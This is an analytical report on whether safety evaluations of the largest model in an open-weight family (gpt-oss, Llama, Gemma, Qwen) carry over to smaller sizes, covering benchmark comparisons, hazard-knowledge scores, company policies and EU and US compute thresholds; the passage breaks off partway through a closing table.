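Outside tests normally begin after the weights are public, too late to inform the decision to release them. If a tester finds that a 14B model gives real help with a pathogen, Alibaba can do little more than handle its next release differently. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nobody can patch a deployed open-weight model, so once someone shares a string of text that defeats its refusals, others can use that string indefinitely.

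Outsiders could do some testing of Qwen3.8-Max through Alibaba's servers in the week between its announcement and the release of its weights. But an uplift study takes much longer than a week, and they could not fine-tune the model as an attacker would until they had the weights.

Later tests are also valuable because outsiders have the weights. They can remove refusals and train the model for a harmful task without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with a closed model. They can also repeat tests as tools improve, so a test from 2026 may reveal abilities in Qwen3 that nobody could have measured in 2025.

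The results can still inform several decisions. A company can choose another model or limit the tools its agents may use. Hosting services can add filters for their own customers, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. People who defend networks or screen orders for synthetic DNA can learn what attackers already have. A developer can also use the findings in its next release. Stan, for example, links the safety changes in Qwen4-Max to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models.

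## When does a test of the largest model tell us about a smaller one?

A test of the largest model is good evidence about a smaller one if the larger model falls well short of the danger level and the smaller one is no better at the task. OpenAI, Meta and Google all relied on some version of this reasoning, whether or not they stated it. It usually holds within a model family because capability tends to rise with size. But two sizes can perform very differently in one subject and almost equally in another, and a result for one generation's largest model may not apply to the next generation's small models.

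### The argument and its margin

Let *C*(small) and *C*(large) be the two models' capability in one domain, such as biology, when a skilled attacker brings out everything each model can do. Let *T* be the capability threshold in that domain. The argument has two premises:

1. *C*(small) ≤ *C*(large)
2. *C*(large) < *T*

It follows that *C*(small) < *T*. The logic is valid, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

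Developers cannot observe *C* directly. They have a test score, which may understate the model's full ability by some amount *g* because elicitation is never perfect. The small model may also turn out to be better than the large one by some amount *e*. The conclusion still holds as long as

score(large) + *g* + *e* < *T*

Suppose the threshold is 60, the large model scores 45, and the testers may have missed up to 5 points of its ability. Its true level could then be 50, which is 10 points below the threshold. The small model could beat that level by 9 points and still be below the threshold. If the large model had scored 56 instead, its true level could be 61, and the test would not show that either model is below the threshold. When there is a margin, a result for the large model therefore still applies to a small model that nearly ties with it, and stops applying only if the small model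 beats the large one by more than the margin.

The argument also applies only when the large model is below the threshold. If the large model is above it, the small one could be on either side, and someone has to test the small one to find out.

Capability in a domain depends on several skills, and the most important one to compare across model sizes is the one that limits the large model. OpenAI placed gpt-oss-120b below its High threshold in biology mainly because the model was poor at debugging laboratory procedures, although it beat experts on another test. For gpt-oss-20b to be below High for the same reason, it has to be no better at debugging procedures, so its other biology scores matter much less.

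OpenAI used similar reasoning about the 120b itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the fine-tuned 120b with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The 120b scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. A one-point lead on one test is unlikely to close the gap between o3 and High, but readers can't check this because OpenAI gives only expert scores for tacit knowledge, not an indicative threshold like the 80th-percentile expert score it uses for TroubleshootingBench. Still, this comparison had biology scores for both models, which a comparison of the 120b with the 20b would lack.

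### What the two models need to have in common

The first premise is most plausible when both models learned from similar data by similar methods. Gemma 3 is a fairly good example. Google trained all four sizes by distillation, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives 14 trillion tokens of training data for the 27B, 12 trillion for the 12B, 4 trillion for the 4B and 2 trillion for the 1B. The smaller models had fewer parameters and less training data, so there is little reason to expect any of them to outperform the 27B.

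Gemma 4 12B fits less well. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes it as the only model in the family that feeds images and sound almost directly into the language model instead of through separate encoders. Google trained it from scratch on this design. As noted earlier, the 12B did better than the larger 26B at command-line work. It also scored higher on a simulated telecoms support task (54.4 against 43.0). The 26B uses only 3.8 billion parameters at a time, which may explain these results more than the 12B's design does. Either way, a test of the 26B would be a poor upper bound for the 12B as an agent.

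#### Equal effort

Testers also need to bring out the large model's ability at least as fully as an attacker would bring out the small one's. For example, users can set how long the gpt-oss models reason before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, OpenAI reports 47.9% for the 120b at low effort and 60.7% for the 20b at high effort. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, it reports 50.4% for the 120b at low effort and 91.7% for the 20b at high effort, both without tools. A developer that tested only the large model, and only at low effort, would therefore underestimate what the small model can do on these tests.

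OpenAI avoided this problem by testing the fine-tuned 120b at the highest setting. It also tried to raise the model's hacking scores in other ways, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points, which suggests *g* was small for those methods.

#### The same tools and inputs

A small model usually accepts the same types of input as a large one, or fewer. Gemma 3 1B cannot read images, while the three larger sizes can, so a test of the 27B with images would cover abilities the 1B lacks.

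In Gemma 4, the three smaller models (E2B, E4B and 12B) accept audio, but the 26B and 31B do not. A test of the 31B therefore cannot cover a phone scam in which the model has to follow what the victim is saying. Google would have to test one of the smaller models for that, and the 12B would be the natural choice.

### A worked example: gpt-oss

OpenAI published ordinary benchmark scores for both gpt-oss models, so readers can check the first premise roughly. These are the scores at high reasoning effort:

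| Benchmark | What it tests | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, with tools | Graduate-level science | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Graduate-level science | 80.1 | 71.5 |
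| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Customer service with software tools | 67.8 | 54.8 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | The most difficult of these | 30.0 | 10.8 |

The 20b's 0.8-point lead on AIME means very little. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead is less than one problem, and both models are close to a perfect score. The 1.7-point gap on SWE-bench is also small. It is about eight of the 477 tasks OpenAI uses, which could easily be chance. At medium effort the 20b was slightly ahead, at 53.2 against 52.6.

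#### Biology

The 20b is much weaker than the 120b on tests that require a lot of knowledge. It scored 15 points lower on HealthBench and answered fewer than half as many questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Longer reasoning does not make up for this. Going from low to high effort raised the 20b's score by 23 points on SWE-bench but by only 2 on HealthBench, where it remained well below the 53.0 that the 120b scored at low effort.

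One likely reason is the models' design. The 120b has nearly six times as many total parameters as the 20b, which gives it far more room to store facts. But OpenAI lists 5.1 billion parameters in use per token for the 120b and 3.6 billion for the 20b, so the two models are much closer in computation per token.

For biological weapons, the 120b's result is probably a cautious upper bound for the 20b. Tools weaken this inference a little, because a model that can look things up needs less stored knowledge. In OpenAI's results, tools added 2.7 points to the 20b's GPQA score and 0.8 to the 120b's. On Humanity's Last Exam, they cut the 120b's lead over the 20b from 4.0 points to 1.7. In OpenAI's study, most of the fine-tuned 120b's gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser, and an attacker could also give the 20b a browser.

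#### Hacking

The evidence is mixed for hacking. SWE-bench suggests that the 20b and 120b are about equal at long programming tasks. With tools, their ratings in Codeforces programming contests were also close, at 2516 and 2622. But the 20b was 10 points behind at editing code and 13 points behind at customer service, where a model has to use software correctly over a long conversation. OpenAI found that the 120b mostly failed its hacking tests through general mistakes as an agent, so the customer service gap may be as relevant as the SWE-bench result.

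The 120b's hacking result is therefore better treated as an estimate of the 20b's hacking ability than as a generous upper bound. The main evidence that the 20b is below High is that the 120b fell well short of that threshold in the simulated networks. The 20b's smaller size adds little to that evidence.

#### Why ordinary benchmarks are only a proxy

None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous skill. HealthBench measures how well a model answers patients and health professionals, which depends on medical knowledge, tact and knowing when to send someone to a doctor, and involves no laboratory work. In SWE-bench, a model repairs a fault that someone has already described, while a hacker has to find one in a system that other people are defending.

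A benchmark can also be too easy or too hard to separate two models. AIME with tools was too easy for both gpt-oss models, and GPQA was too hard for the small Llama models. In its card for Llama 3.2, Meta reports that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 32.8 on GPQA, not far above chance. Someone who looked only at that result would conclude that the two models knew the same amount of science. They also nearly tied on the tool-use benchmark BFCL v2, at 67.0 and 67.1. But the 8B was clearly ahead on general knowledge (69.4 against 63.4 on MMLU) and on school mathematics (84.5 against 77.7 on GSM8K).

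### Hazard tests across a whole family

A better check is to give every model size the same test of dangerous knowledge. Four researchers at FAR.AI did this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons and hacking. They recorded which of the four answers the model rated most likely, so refusals could not lower a model's score.

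| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% |

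In both families, each model scored higher than the next smaller one in all three subjects. This is the most direct evidence for the first premise, and it supports Meta's decision to apply the results of its weapons tests on the 70B and 405B to Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The 3B scored 19 points below the 405B in biology and 27 points below it in chemistry. Meta could have published a comparison like this instead of only stating that the models were less capable.

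The WMDP scores also show that the GPQA tie between the 3B and the 8B was misleading. The 8B was ahead by 7 points in both biology and chemistry and by 6 in cyber.

The score gaps between model sizes are uneven, however. Qwen2.5 32B was within 3 points of the 72B in every subject, and Llama 3.1 70B was within 2 points of the 405B in biology. The second-largest model in a family may therefore have almost no more safety margin than a test shows for the largest.

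The WMDP results also complicate the contrast between biology and hacking in the gpt-oss scores. Guessing would give 25%, so Llama 3.2 3B scored 41 points above chance in biology, about two-thirds of the 405B model's 60, and 15 points above chance in cyber, about two-fifths of the larger model's 37. The small model was therefore closer to the large one in biology than in cyber, though this may be because the biology questions were easier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that small models fall furthest behind in biology in every family.

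Size is a poor guide to capability across model families. Qwen2.5 32B scored 61% in cyber, almost the same score as Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. A developer can't treat another company's model as an upper bound for its own smaller model just because the other model is larger.

The study covers only two model families from 2024, and WMDP tests knowledge rather than how much practical help a model can give. In both Meta's phishing test and Google's suspicious-link test, a smaller model did better than a larger one, so the first premise needs separate evidence for persuasion and deception.

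#### Refusals do not carry over

The released models also differed in how often they answered dangerous questions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 39% of the biology questions, while the 405B answered 3% and the 8B almost none. In Qwen2.5, the 0.5B answered 74% and the 72B answered 21%. Larger Qwen models refused more often, but among the Llama models, the 70B refused least often.

Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size in Phi-3 either, so a developer that assumes its smaller models refuse as often as its largest could be badly wrong. Refusal depends on how each model's safety training turned out, which can differ between two models trained on nearly the same data.

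### How quickly old results expire

So far the comparison has been between models of the same generation. Developers also rely on results for older models, and small models improve quickly. Google describes Gemma 3 4B as competitive with Gemma 2 27B, a model almost seven times its size. The scores in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* support that claim in some subjects but not others:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
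|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| FACTS Grounding (answering from a document) | 62.4 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 34.3 | 30.8 | 40.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 56.9 | 43.6 | 60.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

Gemma 3 4B beat the older Gemma 2 27B on three of the nine benchmarks that Google reports for both, two of them in mathematics, but was well behind in programming and knowledge. Google's hacking results for Gemma 2 27B might therefore still have been a reasonable upper bound for Gemma 3 4B. They were not a reasonable upper bound for Gemma 3 12B, which beat the older model on eight of the nine benchmarks, including the one for programming, and did worse only on recall of facts.

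The same thing happened about a year later with a still smaller model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B was far ahead in programming (44.0 against 29.1 on LiveCodeBench), about level in science, and behind in general knowledge (60.0 against 67.6 on MMLU-Pro). Part of the gain came from its "thinking" mode. On a test of hard command-line tasks, neither model scored above 4%.

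In both generations, small models caught up faster in mathematics and reasoning than in factual knowledge. An old test of a large model is therefore likely to stay valid longer for risks that depend on recalling many facts than for risks that depend on working through a problem. How long it stays valid also depends on how far below the threshold the large model was. If it was barely below the threshold in 2024, we could learn little from its test about a small model from 2026.

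The elicitation methods behind a result also become outdated. As attackers' tools improve, *g* grows, and the old score reflects less of what either model can do.

### Capability and risk

A small model can add to the danger even if it is less capable than a large one, because risk also depends on how many people use a model and whether anyone can stop them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says its comparison of open models left out several factors, including how easy a model is to fine-tune and run.

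Small models are easier to run. The files for gpt-oss-20b take up 12.8 gibibytes, compared with 60.8 for the 120b. In Meta's tests, a compressed Llama 3.2 3B needed less than 4 gigabytes of memory on a phone and produced about 20 tokens a second. Google lists 0.8 gigabytes for the compressed weights of Gemma 4 E2B and 19.2 for the 31B.

Smaller models are also cheaper to alter. Meta used about 1,600 hours of chip time for several extra rounds of training on one of its compressed 3B models, compared with 460,000 hours to train the original. At $2 an hour, the extra rounds would cost about $3,200. The FAR.AI researchers could alter every Llama model up to 70B with their standard software on one machine with eight data-centre chips, but had to make special arrangements for the 405B.

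Use of a small model is also easier to hide and harder to stop, because nobody else can see the requests or cut off access when it runs on a laptop.

These factors could outweigh a difference in capability. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people with harmful aims can run a large model, which gives each of them a 2% chance of causing a serious harm they could not have caused otherwise. Suppose also that 1,000 such people can run a small model, which gives each of them a 0.5% chance. On average, the large model would lead to two serious harms and the small one to five. A threshold based on the help given to each person would still rank the large model as more dangerous.

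The difference in access between gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b is probably smaller than their hardware requirements suggest. The 120b model needs only one 80-gigabyte chip, which people can rent. Releasing the 20b model as well mainly extends access to people who cannot rent a chip or do not want to be traced. The difference is greater for a model such as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, too many for most people who want to run it privately.

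A capability test of the small model would show what each person who misused it could do, while a result for the largest model gives only an upper limit on that. But testing the small model would not measure how many people would misuse it.

### Is it enough to test the largest model?

The main argument for testing only the largest model is that thorough tests take scarce people and time. A developer with a fixed budget learns more from one deep study of its most capable model than from five shallow studies with fewer participants each. Farabet and Warkentin describe Google's approach as "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities". This is sensible if Google measures the capabilities first.

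Applying the largest model's result to a smaller model is usually cautious as well. If the 405B gives no significant help with a weapon, the 1B is very unlikely to, so a separate uplift study of the 1B would be wasted effort. The EU's code of practice accepts related reasoning for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

These are good reasons not to repeat the most expensive studies at every size, but much weaker reasons to skip hazard tests on the smaller models entirely. The FAR.AI researchers ran WMDP on eleven models with one eight-chip machine. Large developers already run dozens of ordinary benchmarks on every size they release, so they could add automated tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking at little extra cost. If a smaller model scored well below the largest, the developer could cite those scores as its reason for not testing the smaller model further.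 If it came close or scored higher, as gpt-oss-20b did on software repairs, the developer could check whether the margin was wide enough and, if not, run the full study on both models.

Testing only the largest model is also not enough once that model is too dangerous to release openly. A company might then keep it on its own servers and publish only the smaller ones. Meta was in a similar position with Muse Spark 1.1, since it could not rule out that the model would be high risk without safeguards. A result like that does not show that a 30B model distilled from the same line is safe, so the developer needs to test the smaller models that people will be able to download.

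Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI end *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by warning that "even small-scale open-source models" may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest developing ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and investing in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

The warning has become more pressing as smaller models have improved. On GPQA Diamond without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 in August 2025. Less than a year later, Google reported 84.3 for Gemma 4 31B and 78.8 for Gemma 4 12B, a model meant for laptops. On Humanity's Last Exam, also without tools, the 31B scored 19.5 and gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9, although the 12B scored only 5.2. The two companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little. But the 31B is ahead of gpt-oss-120b on both, so OpenAI's worst-case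 study of gpt-oss-120b can no longer serve as an upper bound for an open model a quarter of its size.

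## Do company policies, laws or reporting standards require results for each size?

Company policies, laws and reporting standards mostly do not require results for each size. Policies and laws on severe risks focus on the most advanced models and do not cover most small open-weight models. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on sizes. It lets a company treat one model as no riskier than another it has already assessed, but only if benchmark scores support the comparison and the company justifies it to a regulator. The company does not have to publish that justification.

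### Company policies

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless existing safeguards address the risk. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, existing models whose weights it decides to publish, and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release.

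OpenAI's policy required it to test gpt-oss-20b only if that model had a plausible chance of reaching High, regardless of its size. Because the 120b had stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the 20b had no such chance and that the policy required no dangerous-capability test of it. OpenAI did not publish such a decision. It promises to disclose the scope and results of testing for "major deployments", which could be read to include or exclude a smaller model released alongside a larger one.

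In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This rule fits gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which was fine-tuned from a tested model, but fits gpt-oss-20b less well because that model had its own training run. The rule also depends on someone noticing an unexpected gain, which usually requires measurement. Ordinary benchmarks can serve as a first check, and OpenAI published those for gpt-oss-20b.

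On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second policy for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It covers only models that meet the definitions in Californian and EU law. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it is more likely to cover a small model.

#### Meta

Meta had no published framework of this kind when it released the Llama 3 models. Its first, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), covers only forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which small models would rarely do. Meta still published a preparedness report on its 32B Code World Model, which was strong for its size but probably not among the most advanced models overall.

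Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy in April 2026. A model now counts as "Frontier AI" if it meets any of these conditions:

- Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic-risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.

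The last condition could cover a small model. If Meta had found a large model dangerous in 2026 and a 30B model matched it in 2027, the policy would cover the 30B model. It probably did not cover Muse Glimmer, because Meta considered Glimmer broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta had rated "moderate or lower" risk. The policy therefore probably did not require Meta to publish a preparedness report on Glimmer, and the ratings in Glimmer's card went further than required.

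Meta could have replaced part of the inference about Glimmer by running an inexpensive hacking test from its own policy and publishing the score. The test gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple capture-the-flag challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower and does not require harder tests. For comparison, the Code World Model solved a quarter of the Cybench challenges.

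Under the framework, a model with a minor modification, such as light fine-tuning or a new tool, keeps the risk rating of the underlying model. Meta will publish a new report if a change materially raises capability in a risk domain, and will update a report if a model moves from a closed service to an open release, as Muse Spark 1.2 did. These rules do not address smaller models distilled from larger ones.

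The 2026 policy sets stricter testing requirements for open-weight models. Before releasing weights, Meta commits to training the model in the relevant dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, a step it left out for the Code World Model. But the policy also relaxes the consequences of a "high" rating. Under the 2025 policy, that rating meant "do not release" until the risk came down to moderate. Meta can now deploy the model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For an open release, those safeguards would have to work even if an attacker retrains the model.

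#### Google, Microsoft and Alibaba

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google focuses on its most capable models and checks whether they are approaching set capability levels. The framework does not require a separate result for each size in a model family. Google can therefore meet much of the policy by testing Gemini, which is more capable than Gemma. This is consistent with Google's statement that its testing of Gemma 4 upholds the framework, although readers cannot tell which tests it means.

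Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, after Phi-3 and Phi-4. Under the framework, Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It then runs deeper tests of weapons, cyberattack and autonomy capabilities only on models that show frontier-level ability. The later Phi models are small and were probably never candidates, which would explain why their reports contain no such tests. Benchmark screening is a sensible way to catch a small model that reasons unusually well, but Microsoft has not said whether it screened Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which came close to DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science.

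Alibaba appears to have published no equivalent policy. Outsiders therefore have no company rule against which to check the Qwen releases.

### The EU's rule for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they comply. It sets out how they should assess four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

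Under the Code, a company may classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another model, the "safe reference model", separately for each risk. A small model could therefore qualify on weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

#### The reference model

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
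2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows an older model to count as a "safe reference model" without having been tested. Llama 3.1 8B could qualify because it was on the market in 2024, even though Meta has never published a result for it by name on how much it helps an attacker. Models released after July 2025, such as gpt-oss-120b, would have to complete the full assessment first. Without the exemption for older models, companies would have had to assess every one of them, and years of public use without a known catastrophe are some evidence that these models are safe.

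#### The comparison

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The company does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for example in capabilities or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

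Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information. Their conditions closely fit inferences from a large model to a small one, and meeting them requires evidence where several developers offered only an assertion. The table applies the conditions to some of the releases as an illustration, whether or not the AI Act covers those models.

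| New model | Reference model | How the comparison would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 405B | Passes for weapons knowledge, since it scored far lower on hazard questions in biology and chemistry |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Llama 3.1 8B | Depends on whether images allow a new kind of harm |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Uncertain, since it scored higher on mathematics, science and following instructions |
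| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Probably passes for biology; closer for cyberattack because the two nearly tied on software repairs |
| Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Passes on command-line work, but its audio input could matter for manipulation |

Judging each risk separately matters for a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, which did better than the 405B model at phishing, so it could fail the comparison for manipulation but pass it for weapons.

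#### What the company may skip

Under Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company whose model qualifies for a given risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk before release, and does not have to give such evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months.

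The exemptions do not include the company's own tests. The company still has to analyse the model's risks and report to the AI Office, although it need not repeat earlier assessments of the model that remain appropriate. The report has to justify the choice of reference model and the comparison. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, and people could keep downloading an open-weight model during that time.

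Companies must normally publish a summary of their report where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, but another exemption removes this requirement for similarly safe or safer models. A regulator could therefore hold a detailed argument for releasing a small model while the model card included none of it.

#### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta or Alibaba. Meta announced that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but they have to show their compliance in another way. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families include some of the most widely used small open-weight models.

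### Which sizes the laws cover

The Code's safety rules apply only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26.

#### A worked calculation

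A standard estimate of the computing used to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are needed to produce a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens and the 8B on about 15 trillion:

- **405B:** 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
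- **8B:** 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

The same formula gives these results for two more models:

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | California and New York threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

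Only the 405B exceeds the EU threshold, and none of the models exceeds the American one. The 8B would need about 208 trillion tokens of training to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta and Google released all four models before the duties tied to these thresholds took effect (August 2025 in the EU), so the table shows which sizes exceed each threshold, not what the companies were required to do at the time. It also leaves out fine-tuning, which the laws count, but including it would be unlikely to change any of these results.

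The "similarly safe or safer" rule would therefore not apply to most small models. A company that released a new family like Llama 3.1 would have to assess the 405B but could release the 8B without any comparison, because the safety chapter would not cover the 8B. The rule is mainly useful for comparing two models that are both above the threshold.

The Code treats different versions of a model together and includes versions that people use widely. If the AI Office regarded a small model as a version of a large one, a popular 1B or 8B model would be part of the large model's assessment. But the examples of versions in Future of Life Institute's text differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, not in size.

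#### Models that use only some of their parameters

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, so a very large model can fall below the threshold if it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion per token, so its main training run would need about 40 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million chip-hours suggests that gpt-oss-120b was probably below the EU threshold. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, and training usually achieves less than half that speed. The compute threshold alone would therefore probably not have brought the model under the Code's safety rules, but OpenAI's worst-case study of it is still the most thorough published test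 of any model in these families.

#### Distilled models

Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small model can learn cheaply from a large one that was expensive to train. The laws deal with this only in part:

- **EU.** The AI Act's recitals count computing used to generate synthetic training data. A teacher model's outputs could therefore count towards the student's total, but the recitals do not mention the computing that went into training the teacher. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.
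- **California.** SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no separate rule for distillation.
- **New York.** The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so the earlier bill is not a safe guide to what the act now covers.

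Counting the compute used to train their teachers would not put some distilled models over the EU threshold. Training Llama 3.2 1B on 9 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^22 operations. Adding all the training compute of its two teachers, the 8B and 70B models, brings the total to about 7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Teacher compute matters more for a model such as Muse Glimmer, whose teacher was much larger. Even New York's earlier rule would have missed many small models, because $5 million pays for 2.5 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

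#### What the American laws ask for

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Unlike the EU's exemption for similar models, this rule makes some information public. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is over two and a half times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A company can release a smaller model from the same family, below that threshold, without publishing anything about it under this rule.

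#### Is compute the right threshold?

Compute is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, and a company cannot lower it by testing badly. A compute threshold also spares small developers from rules meant for the most advanced models. But a fixed threshold does not track what a small model can do. Gemma 4 31B scored higher on graduate-level science than much larger models from a year or two earlier, and a law based only on compute would not account for that.

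The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter were also dissatisfied with the EU threshold, but mainly because it could cover too many models. In a statement that Future of Life Institute reproduces, they say they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would soon exceed 10^25. They proposed raising the threshold or exploring thresholds based on other factors, including capability. Raising it would exclude even more model sizes in open-weight families. A capability threshold could include a small model that performed well enough, but someone would have to test it first.

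### Reporting standards

Under STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, developers would identify the version of the model they tested, which would remove some of the ambiguity in phrases such as "Gemma models" and "the gpt-oss models". Meta's Llama 3.2 card would also get little credit under STREAM, because it cites the uplift study without giving the results. However, the standard is voluntary and applies only to chemical and biological tests. It covers how developers report a test and does not require them to test each size.

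The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on one flagship model, so a company loses no points for publishing nothing about its smaller ones. The low average for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek suggests that disclosure is poor even for the models that receive the most attention, but it doesn't show whether disclosure is better or worse for other sizes. An index could check this with little extra work by scoring whether developers state the model size for each dangerous-capability result and explain how they treated the other sizes.

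### What a checkable card would contain

A developer could make an extension of results checkable in a few lines. Here is an invented example for a 4B model:

> We ran our biology study only on the final 30B, not the 4B, after removing the 30B's refusals and fine-tuning it on biology. It scored 41, below our threshold of 60. On the same automated laboratory questions, the 30B scored 52 and the 4B scored 29. Both models accept only text and had the same training data. We will repeat the comparison if we add tools or if better fine-tuning methods raise the 30B's study score above 50.

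A reader of this card could see how far the large model was from the threshold and how far the small model was behind the large one. The reader could also dispute the claim, for example by fine-tuning the 4B model and publishing a higher score. The table compares these elements with what is public about Llama 3.2 3B and biological weapons. This is one of the clearer cases because Meta at least named the models it relied on.

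| What the card should give | What is public for Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|
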